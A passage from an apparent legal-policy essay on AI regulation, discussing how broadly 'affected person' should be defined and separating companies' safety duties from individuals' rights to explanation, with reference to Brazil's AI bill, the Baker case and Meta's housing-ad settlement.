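Finding the right defendant also becomes harder as effects become more indirect. If house prices fall in the high-risk neighbourhood, the police, the software company, insurers and estate agents may all have contributed. Smuha describes this as a problem of "many hands", which can arise among the makers of a system's components, among the staff of one organisation and across a network of organisations. The problem is part of Smuha's case for public oversight, but it is also a reason against giving each resident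 a personal claim.

Amin's wording would still have excluded too many people. They would have had to prove harm before getting the explanation that might provide the proof. The word "direct" would also let C argue that the harm came from the recruiter's choice and only indirectly from the score.

A broad definition need not lead to too many claims, because legislators can write limits into each right, as they did in Article 86. New York City's hiring law and the Workday case also suggest that few people who could bring a claim do so.

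The Brazilian coalition accepts that most of the stronger rights should depend on a system's risk level, but proposes extending them to anyone who shows danger or actual damage, whatever the level. The teacher could then qualify even if nobody had classed the video tool as high-risk. Under Amin's version, by contrast, people without proof of serious harm would have no rights at all.

### Whom duties protect and who holds rights

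Much of this dispute merges two questions. Legislators have to decide whose safety and interests a company must consider when it designs, tests and uses a system, and who may personally demand something from the company. A single definition of "affected person" often has to answer both, and a definition that works for one question can fail for the other.

Article 8 of the Brazilian bill requires human oversight that seeks to prevent or reduce risks to affected people and groups. If only people who had already suffered serious harm counted as affected, the duty would protect nobody until it was too late to prevent that harm.

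Safety duties and individual rights also differ in cost. A robot maker has to test a robot's brakes only once, however many pedestrians it will pass, but the cost of providing explanations rises with the number of people who can ask for one. It therefore makes sense for safety duties to protect everyone a system may foreseeably harm, and for fewer people to hold individual rights such as the right to an explanation. South Korea's guidelines instead direct companies' protective duties towards their customers, which is Park's main complaint.

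In immigration cases, Canadian courts have long separated who can bring a claim from whose interests officials must consider. When the Supreme Court ruled for Mavis Baker in 1999, it held that officials should have given serious weight to her children's interests. The children did not need to bring their own claim, because their mother could rely on their interests in hers. A welfare office could give the same weight to the interests of a claimant's son without requiring him to bring a claim.

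Remedies that rely on individual cases do not work for people who miss an advert, since none of them has a case to bring. In 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination lawsuit by the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who were eligible to see it, and reduces differences by sex and estimated race. This kind of remedy does not require flat-hunters to discover what they missed, but it does need a public authority with access to the platform's data and the will to use it.

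The teacher needs a right of her own even though nobody made a decision about her. Only she can say whether she consented to the video, and she has the strongest reason to get it removed quickly. A narrow class of right-holders should therefore be defined by whether a person can do something with the right that a regulator or representative could not do as well, rather than by whether the person was "subject to a decision". D meets this test because D knows which dates on the CV are wrong.

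Most residents of the high-risk neighbourhood would fail that test because they would all receive the same explanation of the same rating, which the police could publish once. If the police refused to publish it, or had never assessed the software, Smuha's proposal would let a residents' association go to court over the missing assessment without proving that the rating had harmed any particular person.
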